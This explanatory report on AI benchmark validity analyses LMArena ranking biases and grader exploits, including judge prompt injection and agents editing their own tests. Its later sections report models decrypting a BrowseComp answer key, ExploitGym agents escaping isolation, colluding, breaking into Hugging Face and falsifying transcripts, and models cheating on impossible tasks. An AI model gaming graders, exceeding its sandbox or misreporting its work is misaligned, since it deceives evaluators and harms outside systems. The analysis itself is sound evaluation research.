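Singh and colleagues tested how useful LMArena data is by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from the site. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from LMArena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

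| Share of LMArena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, the paper's headline figure. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human votes, so the result isn't reliable evidence about the live site. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with LMArena's. But that correlation is across models from many developers, so it doesn't guarantee that training a model for one test would raise its score on the other by the same amount.

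The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of overfitting than they look, because MMLU tests knowledge, and a model can become a much better assistant without learning new facts. To show that the gain was specific to LMArena, the team would have needed a test of conversation other than LMArena.

Later work by LMArena's own staff makes the basic claim more credible. Arena (2026) announced in October that training on 5 million of its votes, combined with other reward signals, had lifted the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live leaderboard. The result is for images rather than text, and the images may simply have been better, but access to votes evidently helps a developer win more of them.

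### What voters reward

If LMArena's rating is meant to measure how much its users like an answer, it is valid even for a model trained to please them. But many readers take it as a measure of general quality, and its validity for that purpose depends on why people vote as they do.

In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model. On its natural scale, where β is a model's strength, the extended model is

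log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. For length, z is based on the difference in length divided by the combined length, so 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short.

Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

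*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by Chen, Chiang and colleagues in April 2025, added emojis and tone to the style features controlled for in LMArena's ranking. The coefficient for length was 0.238, more than five times as large as any other. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as often as a model with a 100-point lead beats its opponent. Some of this advantage may arise because better models also write more cheerful answers. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after the team controlled for style and tone, which fits Meta's description of it as a conversational model.

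Neither analysis can separate style from quality completely, because nobody assigned the styles at random. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a maths problem both longer and better, and the adjustment may wrongly remove credit for the quality along with the length. It can also remove too little if a developer finds a stylistic habit that voters like but the features don't capture. A randomised experiment that showed voters the same content in different styles would be more convincing, and Li and colleagues said they planned one.

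Voters also find errors hard to spot. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. Software extracted over 2 million checkable claims from models' answers, and search agents estimated whether each was true. The agents judged about 87% of the claims on the main text leaderboard to be true. Across models, accuracy had only a weak positive relationship with human preference, and most of the models that voters liked best fell in the ranking as accuracy got more weight.

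This is useful evidence of discriminant validity, since it shows that a high rating doesn't establish that a model is accurate. The accuracy score has its own bias, though, because a model that makes no checkable claims can't lose points for false ones. Arena therefore gives accuracy a weight of 25% in the combined ranking and votes the other 75%. This ranking is optional, and the default leaderboard doesn't include accuracy.

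### One scale for all voters and prompts

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single strength, as if all voters wanted roughly the same thing. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested this assumption with 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times. They compared the ranking from each person's votes with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 using Bradley–Terry and 0.43 using Elo, a related method that updates ratings after each vote.

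Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking fails most users. But the users they studied submitted an average of 59 different prompts each, in a dataset of 20 models. If each prompt led to one vote, each model took part in only about six of a user's battles, and a rating based on that user's votes would have a standard error of around 140 points. If the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, even a user who fully agreed with the majority would have ratings that correlated at only about 0.57 with the overall ones.

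The large gap between the two methods also suggests noise. The Bradley–Terry model has no finite solution when one group of models wins every vote against the rest, which happens easily with so few votes, while Elo starts all models at the same rating and adjusts the ratings gradually. People surely differ in what they want from a chatbot, but a better test of this would check whether two halves of a person's votes agree with each other more than with other people's votes.

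The evidence that prompts affect the ratings is clearer. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that LMArena retired before such a shift keeps a rating based on the old mix of prompts. In the team's simulation of four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others. The team also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired.

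Because prompts differ, LMArena publishes separate rankings, including eight for occupational fields and one for "expert" prompts, the most demanding 5.5%. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the expert prompts separate the models more sharply. A narrower set of prompts can therefore both improve discriminating power and make it clearer what the ranking measures, though each ranking then has fewer votes.

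### Why rankings can outlast scores

Researchers worried about repeated testing long before LMArena existed. In machine-learning competitions, teams repeatedly submit predictions for the same hidden test set and see a score each time. Suppose a team submits 1,000 sets of random guesses for 10,000 yes-or-no items. The best set will score about 51.6%. But the team can do much better by reversing every set that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote for each item. The combined guesses score about 60%, although the team has learned nothing that would help it predict the answers to new items.

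*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a defence in which the organisers report a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the previous best. With a margin of two points, almost none of the 1,000 random sets would give the team new information, so the team could not combine them.

A similar rule on LMArena would stop developers from learning much from small score differences between variants. It would not completely remove the advantage of picking the best of 27, since a variant can still clear the margin by luck. The rule also limits only what developers learn from scores, and LMArena shares conversations with them too.

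In practice, reusing a test set has often done less harm than this theory suggests it could. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had long used to compare image classifiers, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Models that did better on the old test also tended to lose less on the new one, whereas we would expect them to lose more if they had succeeded by overfitting. Recht and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder.

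Moritz Hardt, co-author of *The Ladder*, concludes from such results that a benchmark's scores rarely carry over to new data but its rankings often do, so the rankings are more trustworthy. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

The argument holds when a change affects all models in a similar way. If every new score equals a fixed fraction of the old one minus a constant, all the scores can fall without changing the ranking. But private selection raises developers' scores by different amounts. Suppose model A has a true rating of 1400 and its developer tests it once, while model B has a true rating of 1385 and is the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants. On average, B will score 1405 and rank above A.

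If both developers tested 27 variants with similar errors, both would gain about 20 points and A would usually stay ahead. Hardt's argument therefore gives some support for an equal limit on private tests, even a generous one. It gives little reason to trust the leaderboard that Singh and colleagues studied, where one developer had 27 private variants and many had none. It also doesn't support the ranking of the closest rivals at the top, because even small, unequal gains can change their order.

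### The rules now

The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants of an unreleased model and withdraw them. Each variant normally collects at least 1,000 votes, which gives a standard error of about 11 points. Arena then shares the result privately with the developer.

Since September 2025, released models that were privately tested have carried a "preliminary" label until they get enough new votes. This is stricter than LMArena's original promise, which covered only developers that tested more than ten variants in parallel. But the policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough, or whether the old ones still count. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards in July using only votes from that month onwards, so discarding old votes is clearly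 practical.

Other rules address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard rating before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the rating until it can test the released version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an April version of the policy, also let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that can change a model's style) for tests of public models. The current version no longer mentions this option.

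Arena has also adopted part of what Singh and colleagues recommended. It keeps a public list of retired models, and since July 2025 it has given less weight to battles between models that appear often. The reweighting makes the ratings fairer to models with few votes but widens the confidence intervals, so more models are tied. It doesn't equalise access to data, because the models that appear most often still receive the most prompts.

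Arena has not adopted the two recommendations that bear most directly on selection. It sets no fixed limit on private variants and does not publish the results of those that developers withdraw. It has a commercial reason to accommodate developers, since they are among the customers to whom it sells evaluations, according to its *FAQ*. If Arena published only the number of variants tested for each new rating, readers could estimate how much of a new model's lead might be luck, and little would be revealed about unreleased products.

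## Scores earned without doing the task on τ-bench, SWE-Lancer and AlpacaEval

LMArena needs many human votes to rate a new model. AlpacaEval is a cheaper alternative that uses a language model to judge the answers. In 2024, researchers got a top score on it with a program that gave the same useless answer to every prompt. Others have since found similar faults in suites for AI agents, which do tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. These results measure gameability directly, because any score a system gets without doing useful work is unearned.

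### A constant answer on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. The judge is a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. For each prompt, it receives the tested model's answer and a reference answer, and is instructed to reply with only the label of the answer that people would prefer. The tested model's score is its win rate against the reference answers. Because the judge favours long answers, AlpacaEval also calculates a length-controlled win rate.

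In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", which ignore the prompt and always return the same text. Texts containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. But the judge receives its instructions and both answers as one block of text, and it can mistake part of an answer for instructions. A text that exploited this won far more often, and an automated search for a more effective opening raised its win rate further.

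| | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written constant text | 76.8% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Constant text improved by search | 86.5% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified model | 57.5% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

The search used prompts from another dataset, so keeping AlpacaEval's prompts secret would not have prevented the attack. The length correction raised the text's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short.

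On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge had looked reliable by the usual standard, matching the majority of human raters 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for individual people. But those raters were comparing ordinary answers, so their agreement with the judge is weak evidence of how it handles an answer written to confuse it. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found that 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters.

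Zheng and colleagues also tried two defences. One was to publish only reworded versions of the judge's instructions. With the small model Llama 3 8B as the judge, a text they had tuned on the reworded versions still won 92.1% of the time under the real instructions. The other was to filter out text to which a language model assigns low probability, but the hand-written text passed the filter.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend that benchmark designers clearly mark where an answer begins and ends, remove anything in the answer that resembles an instruction, and check the judge's verdicts against fixed rules where possible. They found that WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, still inserted the agent's answer into its judge's instructions without marking where it began and ended.

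### Task validity and outcome validity

A grader can also pass an agent wrongly when no judge model is involved. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help designers find such faults. It divides the inference from a pass to an ability into two steps:

the agent has the ability ⇔ it completes the task ⇔ the grader passes it

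The first step is task validity, which means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second is outcome validity, which means that the grader passes the agent if and only if it completed the task. Both steps can fail in either direction. An agent without the ability can complete a task if the answer is in a file it can open, and an agent with the ability can't complete one that depends on a website that no longer works. Software tests can accept wrong code or, as in SWE-bench Verified, reject correct code.

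τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, shows that the two kinds of validity can be hard to tell apart. Simulated customers contact an airline or a shop, and the agent has to follow the company's rules. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one, and sometimes also looks for required text in the agent's replies. When the agent should refuse, the correct database is the unchanged one, and often the grader requires no text. An agent that does nothing at all therefore passes.

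Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity in their introduction, but their detailed audit lists it under outcome validity. Either can be right, depending on how the task is defined. If the task is to leave the booking unchanged, the empty agent completed it without knowing the rules. But if the agent also has to check the ticket and turn the customer down, the empty agent didn't complete the task and the grader was wrong. A designer has to state the task precisely before anyone can say whether the task or the grader needs repair. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives a rule for the grader, that it should test exactly what the task states.

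### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with how their makers reported results. They then ran experiments to measure the effect of particular faults.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Credit for leaving the database unchanged | An empty agent passes 38% |
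| τ-bench, airline | Also accepts answers buried in irrelevant text | An agent that outputs all the data passes 40% |
| τ-bench, retail | The same two faults | The same agents pass 6% and 9.6% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can alter the tests that grade it | 100% without completing any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests cover too few kinds of input | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
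| OSWorld (desktop computing), browser tasks | Websites changed after release | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

The empty agent's 38% on the airline tasks beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an independent test of τ-bench's grader in which an empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%), slightly less than Zhu and colleagues' figure. The test also replayed a successful run with one database change corrupted, and the grader correctly failed it. The grader therefore seems sound when a task requires a database change, and the empty run's passes come from tasks that require none.

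The OSWorld figure is probably too high. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), so the agent's score could be 28 points too low only if it would have passed all 13 had they worked.

SWE-Lancer ranks second in the Benchmark Health Index, but the index could not have revealed that an agent can change the tests that grade it, because none of the index's components depends on this. The published scores may still all have been earned honestly.

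The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. One of its graders checked for signs that an agent had tried a certain kind of attack, but not whether the attack had worked. Correcting this lowered scores by 32.5 points. The team found another fault because agents passed one type of attack suspiciously often in trial runs.

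Reviewers who use a checklist can still miss serious faults. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity. They also recorded no vulnerabilities in the implementations of SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and MLE-bench (a set of machine-learning competitions). Ten months later, an automated search found ways to get near-perfect scores on all three.

### Automated attacks on graders

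Wang, Li and colleagues, most of them at UC Berkeley, carried out that search with BenchJack, a coding agent that attacks benchmarks. BenchJack first maps how a benchmark runs and where the tested agent's output reaches the grader. It then looks for eight kinds of fault:

- an environment that the agent and the grader share
- answers within the agent's reach
- a grader that runs the agent's output as code
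- a judge model that can take instructions from an answer
- loose text matching
- gaps in the scoring logic
- trust in results that the agent can alter
- permissions the agent doesn't need

Finally, BenchJack writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must follow the benchmark's official procedure and can use only the information and actions a tested model has. This makes the findings easy to check, because the benchmark's own score shows whether the attack worked.

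BenchJack found 219 faults in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them. Most faults affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and those affecting the whole benchmark accounted for nearly all of the damage. A second coding agent then repaired each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked it again.

| Benchmark | Main fault | Tasks still exploitable after repair |
|---|---|---|
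| WebArena | Answers within reach, loose text matching | 0% |
| OSWorld | Trust in results the agent can alter | 0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Shared environment, trust in alterable results | Under 10% |
| AgentBench (mixed agent tasks) | Grader runs the agent's output as code | Under 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Trust in results the agent can alter | About half or more |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Shared environment | About half or more |
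| FrontierSWE (hard software projects) | Shared environment, trust in alterable results | About half or more |
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | Shared environment | About half or more |
| MLE-bench | Answers within reach, gaps in scoring logic | About half or more |
| NetArena (computer networks) | Grader runs the agent's output as code | About half or more |

The first four benchmarks went through three rounds of repair and the other six through one. A single round stopped almost all the original attacks, but on those six BenchJack soon found new attacks that worked nearly as well. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' design. If an agent works in the same environment as its grader, a patch can block one route to the grader but leaves others open. A lasting repair would move the grader out of the agent's reach.

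A rate of 0% means only that BenchJack found no further attack, and a more capable attacker might find one. The team repaired its own copies of the benchmarks, so anyone running the public versions is protected only if the maintainers adopt the changes. BenchJack's results show how much of a score could be unearned, so some scores may be genuine even on a benchmark where every task is exploitable.

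Other automated audits look mainly for faulty tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examined 168 benchmarks and found critical problems, such as ambiguous instructions and wrong answer keys, in more than 25.7% of tasks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This is consistent with the flagged tasks being unfair, but the average would also rise if the auditor tended to flag difficult tasks as ambiguous.

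*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an auditor that reads each task's definition and, where possible, the records of agents' attempts. These records can reveal faults that are hard to see in the definition, such as a grader that rejects a correct answer because its parts are in a different order. This kind of audit complements an attack, which finds ways to pass a task without the ability it tests but isn't designed to find tasks that wrongly fail capable agents.

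### Baselines and an attack before release

Designers can't test every exploit, but they can find a lower bound on how gameable a suite is with little effort, starting by running simple programs that have none of the ability being tested. One submits nothing, another acts at random, and a third always gives the same output, such as all the data it can access. Their scores belong beside the leaderboard. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues audited, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, included such a baseline, which used a search engine.

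Some newer benchmarks do this routinely. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing biological images, runs an empty submission and the correct answers through its grader to check each end of the scale. *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on psychology experiments, ran a random agent ten times on each task. The agent averaged a composite score of 31.3, partly because it gets credit for finishing every experiment. After an earlier run, the benchmark's makers had revised or removed four measures that random play passed too easily.

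Simple baselines aren't enough. AlpacaEval would have passed a test with self-praising texts, which won less than 1% of the time, although another constant text could win 86.5%. The second step is to have an adversary attack the grader before release. The adversary can be a person or a tool like BenchJack, with full knowledge of the grader's code but only the actions available to a tested model. The designer should publish the share of tasks that the adversary passed, before and after repairs, and how much effort the attack took, because an hour's search that finds no fault is much weaker evidence that the grader is sound than a month's search.

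#### How to read 50% when an empty agent gets 38%

A common correction is to calculate how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score the system closes, as *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) does:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.50 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.19

On this reading, an agent that seems to complete half the tasks completes about a fifth of those that require any work. The same correction makes sense for multiple-choice tests, because a system that doesn't know an answer will sometimes guess it. The correction assumes that the system gets credit wherever the baseline does.

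An agent that attempts the tasks may not pass the ones that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, of which 38 require a refusal and 62 require an action.

| Agent | Refusals passed (of 38) | Actions passed (of 62) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| A | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The correction gives the right result for agent A, which completes 19% of the action tasks. Agent B completes 81% of them but also makes every change the rules forbid. Both score 50%, though A needs to become more competent and B needs to follow the rules. For the same reason, the GPT-4o agent's 35% doesn't prove it was worse than useless. The formula gives it about −5%, but the agent could have passed as many as 35 of the 62 action tasks.

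Reporting the two groups separately is better than subtracting a baseline from the total. Designers could also pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the rules allow, and give credit only when an agent handles both correctly, so that an empty agent would score zero. Either change would also improve the suite's structural validity, because a total that adds refusals to actions mixes two tendencies that can work against each other, as refusal and over-refusal do in safety benchmarks.

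### Faults that training finds unasked

Developers are unlikely to submit an empty agent, but the same faults can raise the scores of ordinary agents on real leaderboards. An agent that crashes or gives up during one of τ-bench's refusal tasks passes it, and its developer may never notice. A dishonest developer could also cheat with real answers. Zheng and colleagues added their text to the end of answers from GPT-3.5 and, after further tuning, got win rates above 90% from judges based on Llama 3.

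Training can also lead a model to exploit a flaw in the grader that nobody knows about. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports a training run in which the grader was a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, that compared each answer with a reference solution. The trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and became stock phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The grader kept marking them as correct.

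Zhao and colleagues tested ten empty answers of this kind on other judges. On questions across many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 51.4% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4%, and Claude 4 0.7%. A much smaller Qwen model accepted only 9.0%, so a larger judge is not necessarily more robust.

The team also trained a new judge on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 whose answers contained only the first sentence of a solution and were labeled "no". The new judge accepted almost none of the ten empty answers, even though its training data didn't include them. Further training against it could still uncover a different weakness, which is a reason to repeat the attack after each repair.

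This experiment concerns a grader used in training, not a public benchmark. The result applies most directly to benchmarks when a developer trains a model on tasks whose graders share the benchmark's fault. A weaker form of the process occurs when a developer keeps whichever version of a model scores best. Models also sometimes look for faults on their own during a test.

A trivial baseline would have revealed the problem before training, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked a single blank space as correct 49.7% of the time on the same questions.

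## Models that went after the answers on BrowseComp and ExploitGym

In 2026, without help from their developers, models went after the answers or the grader on BrowseComp, which tests web search, and ExploitGym, which tests hacking. On both, cheating took much the same skills as the tasks, so evaluators couldn't prevent it simply by taking the tools away.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answer key

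BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about obscure facts that a system must find on the live web. Its makers encrypted the answers, which helps keep readable copies out of training data. But the code for running the test is public and contains the decryption key.

In March 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had used that key. According to the newsletter Natural 20, the model had spent millions of tokens on a question, searching in several languages. After hundreds of failed attempts, it began to analyse the question itself and concluded that it looked artificial and might come from a benchmark. The Decoder reports that the model then worked through a list of known benchmarks, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and identified BrowseComp. When its browsing tool couldn't open the answer file, it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets,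 and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

The model did this on two of the 1,266 problems, according to Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis*. Anthropic improved its software for detecting unintended solutions and corrected the scores in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. In a run where several copies of the model worked together, the improved software flagged 11 problems, not all of which involved recognising the benchmark. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran the 11 problems. The model still solved 8, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic made the same correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 5 of its 11 flagged problems on the rerun and fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

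The original score for Opus 4.6 was therefore nearly right. Its standard error is about one point, four times the size of the correction. But the answer file covers the whole benchmark, so a model that used it from the first question could have scored 100%. Opus 4.6 went looking for the file in two of 1,266 cases, and that rate could change with a more persistent model or a larger budget. The blocklist helps only against copies that Anthropic knows about.

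A pass that depends on finding an answer key online gives little reason to expect the model to find what a customer needs, because a customer's question has no answer key online. Someone could still argue that these passes were fair, since tracking down an answer key is impressive web search.

### ExploitGym and the break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a string of characters it should be able to get only through the attack. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, without its usual safeguards against hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but some got around the controls and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

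*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

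Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible to solve honestly. Within four hours, the agents had a way to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack.

The agents kept working because they doubted that the flag would be enough. They had inferred from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that the scorer would also check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues report that this inference was wrong. Hundreds of agents nevertheless spent days on ways to make cheating look legitimate, and that effort led to the break-in.

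In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as searching for solutions to the benchmark, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Better protection for the answers would help against agents that are searching for solutions, but not against agents that can already produce every flag and are studying the scorer.

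The agents also falsified some of the transcripts. Of the roughly 1,300 that OpenAI supplied, more than 96, or over 7%, contained false outputs that misrepresented what the agent had done. All the falsifications that the investigators saw were small tests and easy to notice. The true number could be higher, because convincing falsifications are the least likely to be counted.

### What a pass was worth

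A pass is evidence of ability only if an agent without the ability would probably fail. In the invented example below, a capable agent can pass 80% of tasks without cheating, and a weak agent can pass 5%. Both then learn a general cheat and use it on half of the tasks they would otherwise fail. Reviewers read the records and cancel any pass they recognise as a cheat.

| Situation | Capable agent passes | Weak agent passes | Ratio |
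|---|---|---|---|
| No cheat exists | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Cheat, no review | 90% | 52.5% | 1.7 |
| Cheat, reviewers catch 90% | 81% | 9.8% | 8.3 |
| Cheat, reviewers catch 10% | 89% | 47.8% | 1.9 |

If no one reviews the records, a pass hardly distinguishes the two agents. Reviewing them restores about half of the original ratio, but nearly all of that gain disappears if agents can falsify their records well enough to fool most reviewers.

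The real agents had not reached that point by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier parts of the official transcripts. The agents also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning. Many discussed cheating openly there, and the investigators relied heavily on this reasoning. The records were therefore still useful, but investigators could no longer take them at face value.

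Failures also became harder to interpret. Some agents agreed to risk their own tasks in experiments that might teach the other agents about the scorer, and a number of those who took the risk crashed or ended their runs as a result. These failures are not evidence that the agents lacked the ability to complete their tasks.

The message board also made the statistics less reliable. If agents share a cheat, a hundred passes can all come from one discovery, and a standard error that treats the runs as independent will be far too small.

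The models may still be good at hacking, and OpenAI points out that the break-in itself showed their abilities carry over to real systems. But hundreds of agents carried out the break-in together, so it can't be converted into a score for one agent, which is what a benchmark reports.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Some ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible, so any pass on them had to be a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) had already made tasks impossible on purpose. It uses coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, with tests that Claude Sonnet 4 altered to contradict the instructions.

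Each task has two versions. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong result, such as 5 where the instructions call for 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input. The tested model can see and edit the tests, but its instructions forbid editing them and tell it to stop and explain if it finds a faulty one.

Zhong and colleagues checked that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible by running the original programmers' fix and an empty change against the altered tests. They removed any task where either one passed, which eliminated 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those have no standard solutions. Each version of the final set has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench.

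On any benchmark,

pass rate = share passed honestly + share passed by cheating

and normally only the sum is visible. Impossible tasks make the first term zero, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. Nobody has to read transcripts or guess what the model intended.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The conflicting tasks are the more convincing measure of cheating. A model that passes a one-off task may have trusted the test over the description, as a programmer might if the description seemed out of date. That would still violate the instructions, but it is a milder fault than writing a program that gives two different answers to the same question.

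Changes to the harness had large effects on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks:

| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Strict instructions, with an option to stop and call for a human | 9% | 12% | Much smaller drop |

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored honest performance and stopped them from cheating by changing the tests. This helped most with Claude models, which cheated mainly in that way. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as recognising a particular test and returning the expected answer.

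The results also suggest that a model's tendency to cheat varies with the task and the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but on only 2.9% (3 of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On LiveCodeBench's conflicting tasks, its rate ranged from 1% to 92% depending on how strict the instructions were. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness on a particular kind of task.

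Using the cheating rate to correct ordinary scores would probably understate how many tasks a model solves honestly. If a model honestly passes a share h of the tasks and cheats successfully on a share c of the rest, its score is h + (1 − h)c. With a score of 80% and a cheating rate of 54%, h would be (0.80 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 57%. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. The tasks that a model cannot solve honestly are mostly hard, so the true c for them is probably below 54% and the honest share above 57%. The correction also makes no sense for a standard SWE-bench run, where the tests are hidden.

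Every pass on ImpossibleBench is a known cheat, so the benchmark can also measure how well reviewers detect cheating. Two Claude models that read the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench ones. In one undetected case, the model gave a plausible explanation about keeping the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

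### Attempted cheating in newer models

Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. They counted only successful cheats, and getting a program past contradictory tests takes some skill. A stronger model could therefore have a higher cheating rate even if it tried to cheat no more often than a weaker one.

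In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead counted attempts to cheat in its hacking tests of newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. A language model checked the record of each run for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every tested model attempted to cheat in some runs, and the rates showed no clear trend with capability. AISI suggests that the details of a model's training matter more. The reported rates are minimums, because the language model checking the records can miss attempts.

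Asking the models afterwards did not work well as a check, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheat has affected its published results. The review takes time and can fail. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

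In AISI's most striking case, a setup error had also made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to reach the evaluation infrastructure that it set off a security alert. Repeated failure also encouraged cheating on ImpossibleBench. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times and told them which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Broken tasks, which audits have found in many published benchmarks, can thus lead a capable model to attack the grader, as well as causing it to be marked wrongly. Finding and removing them before a test is therefore partly a security measure.

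### Evaluation awareness in alignment tests

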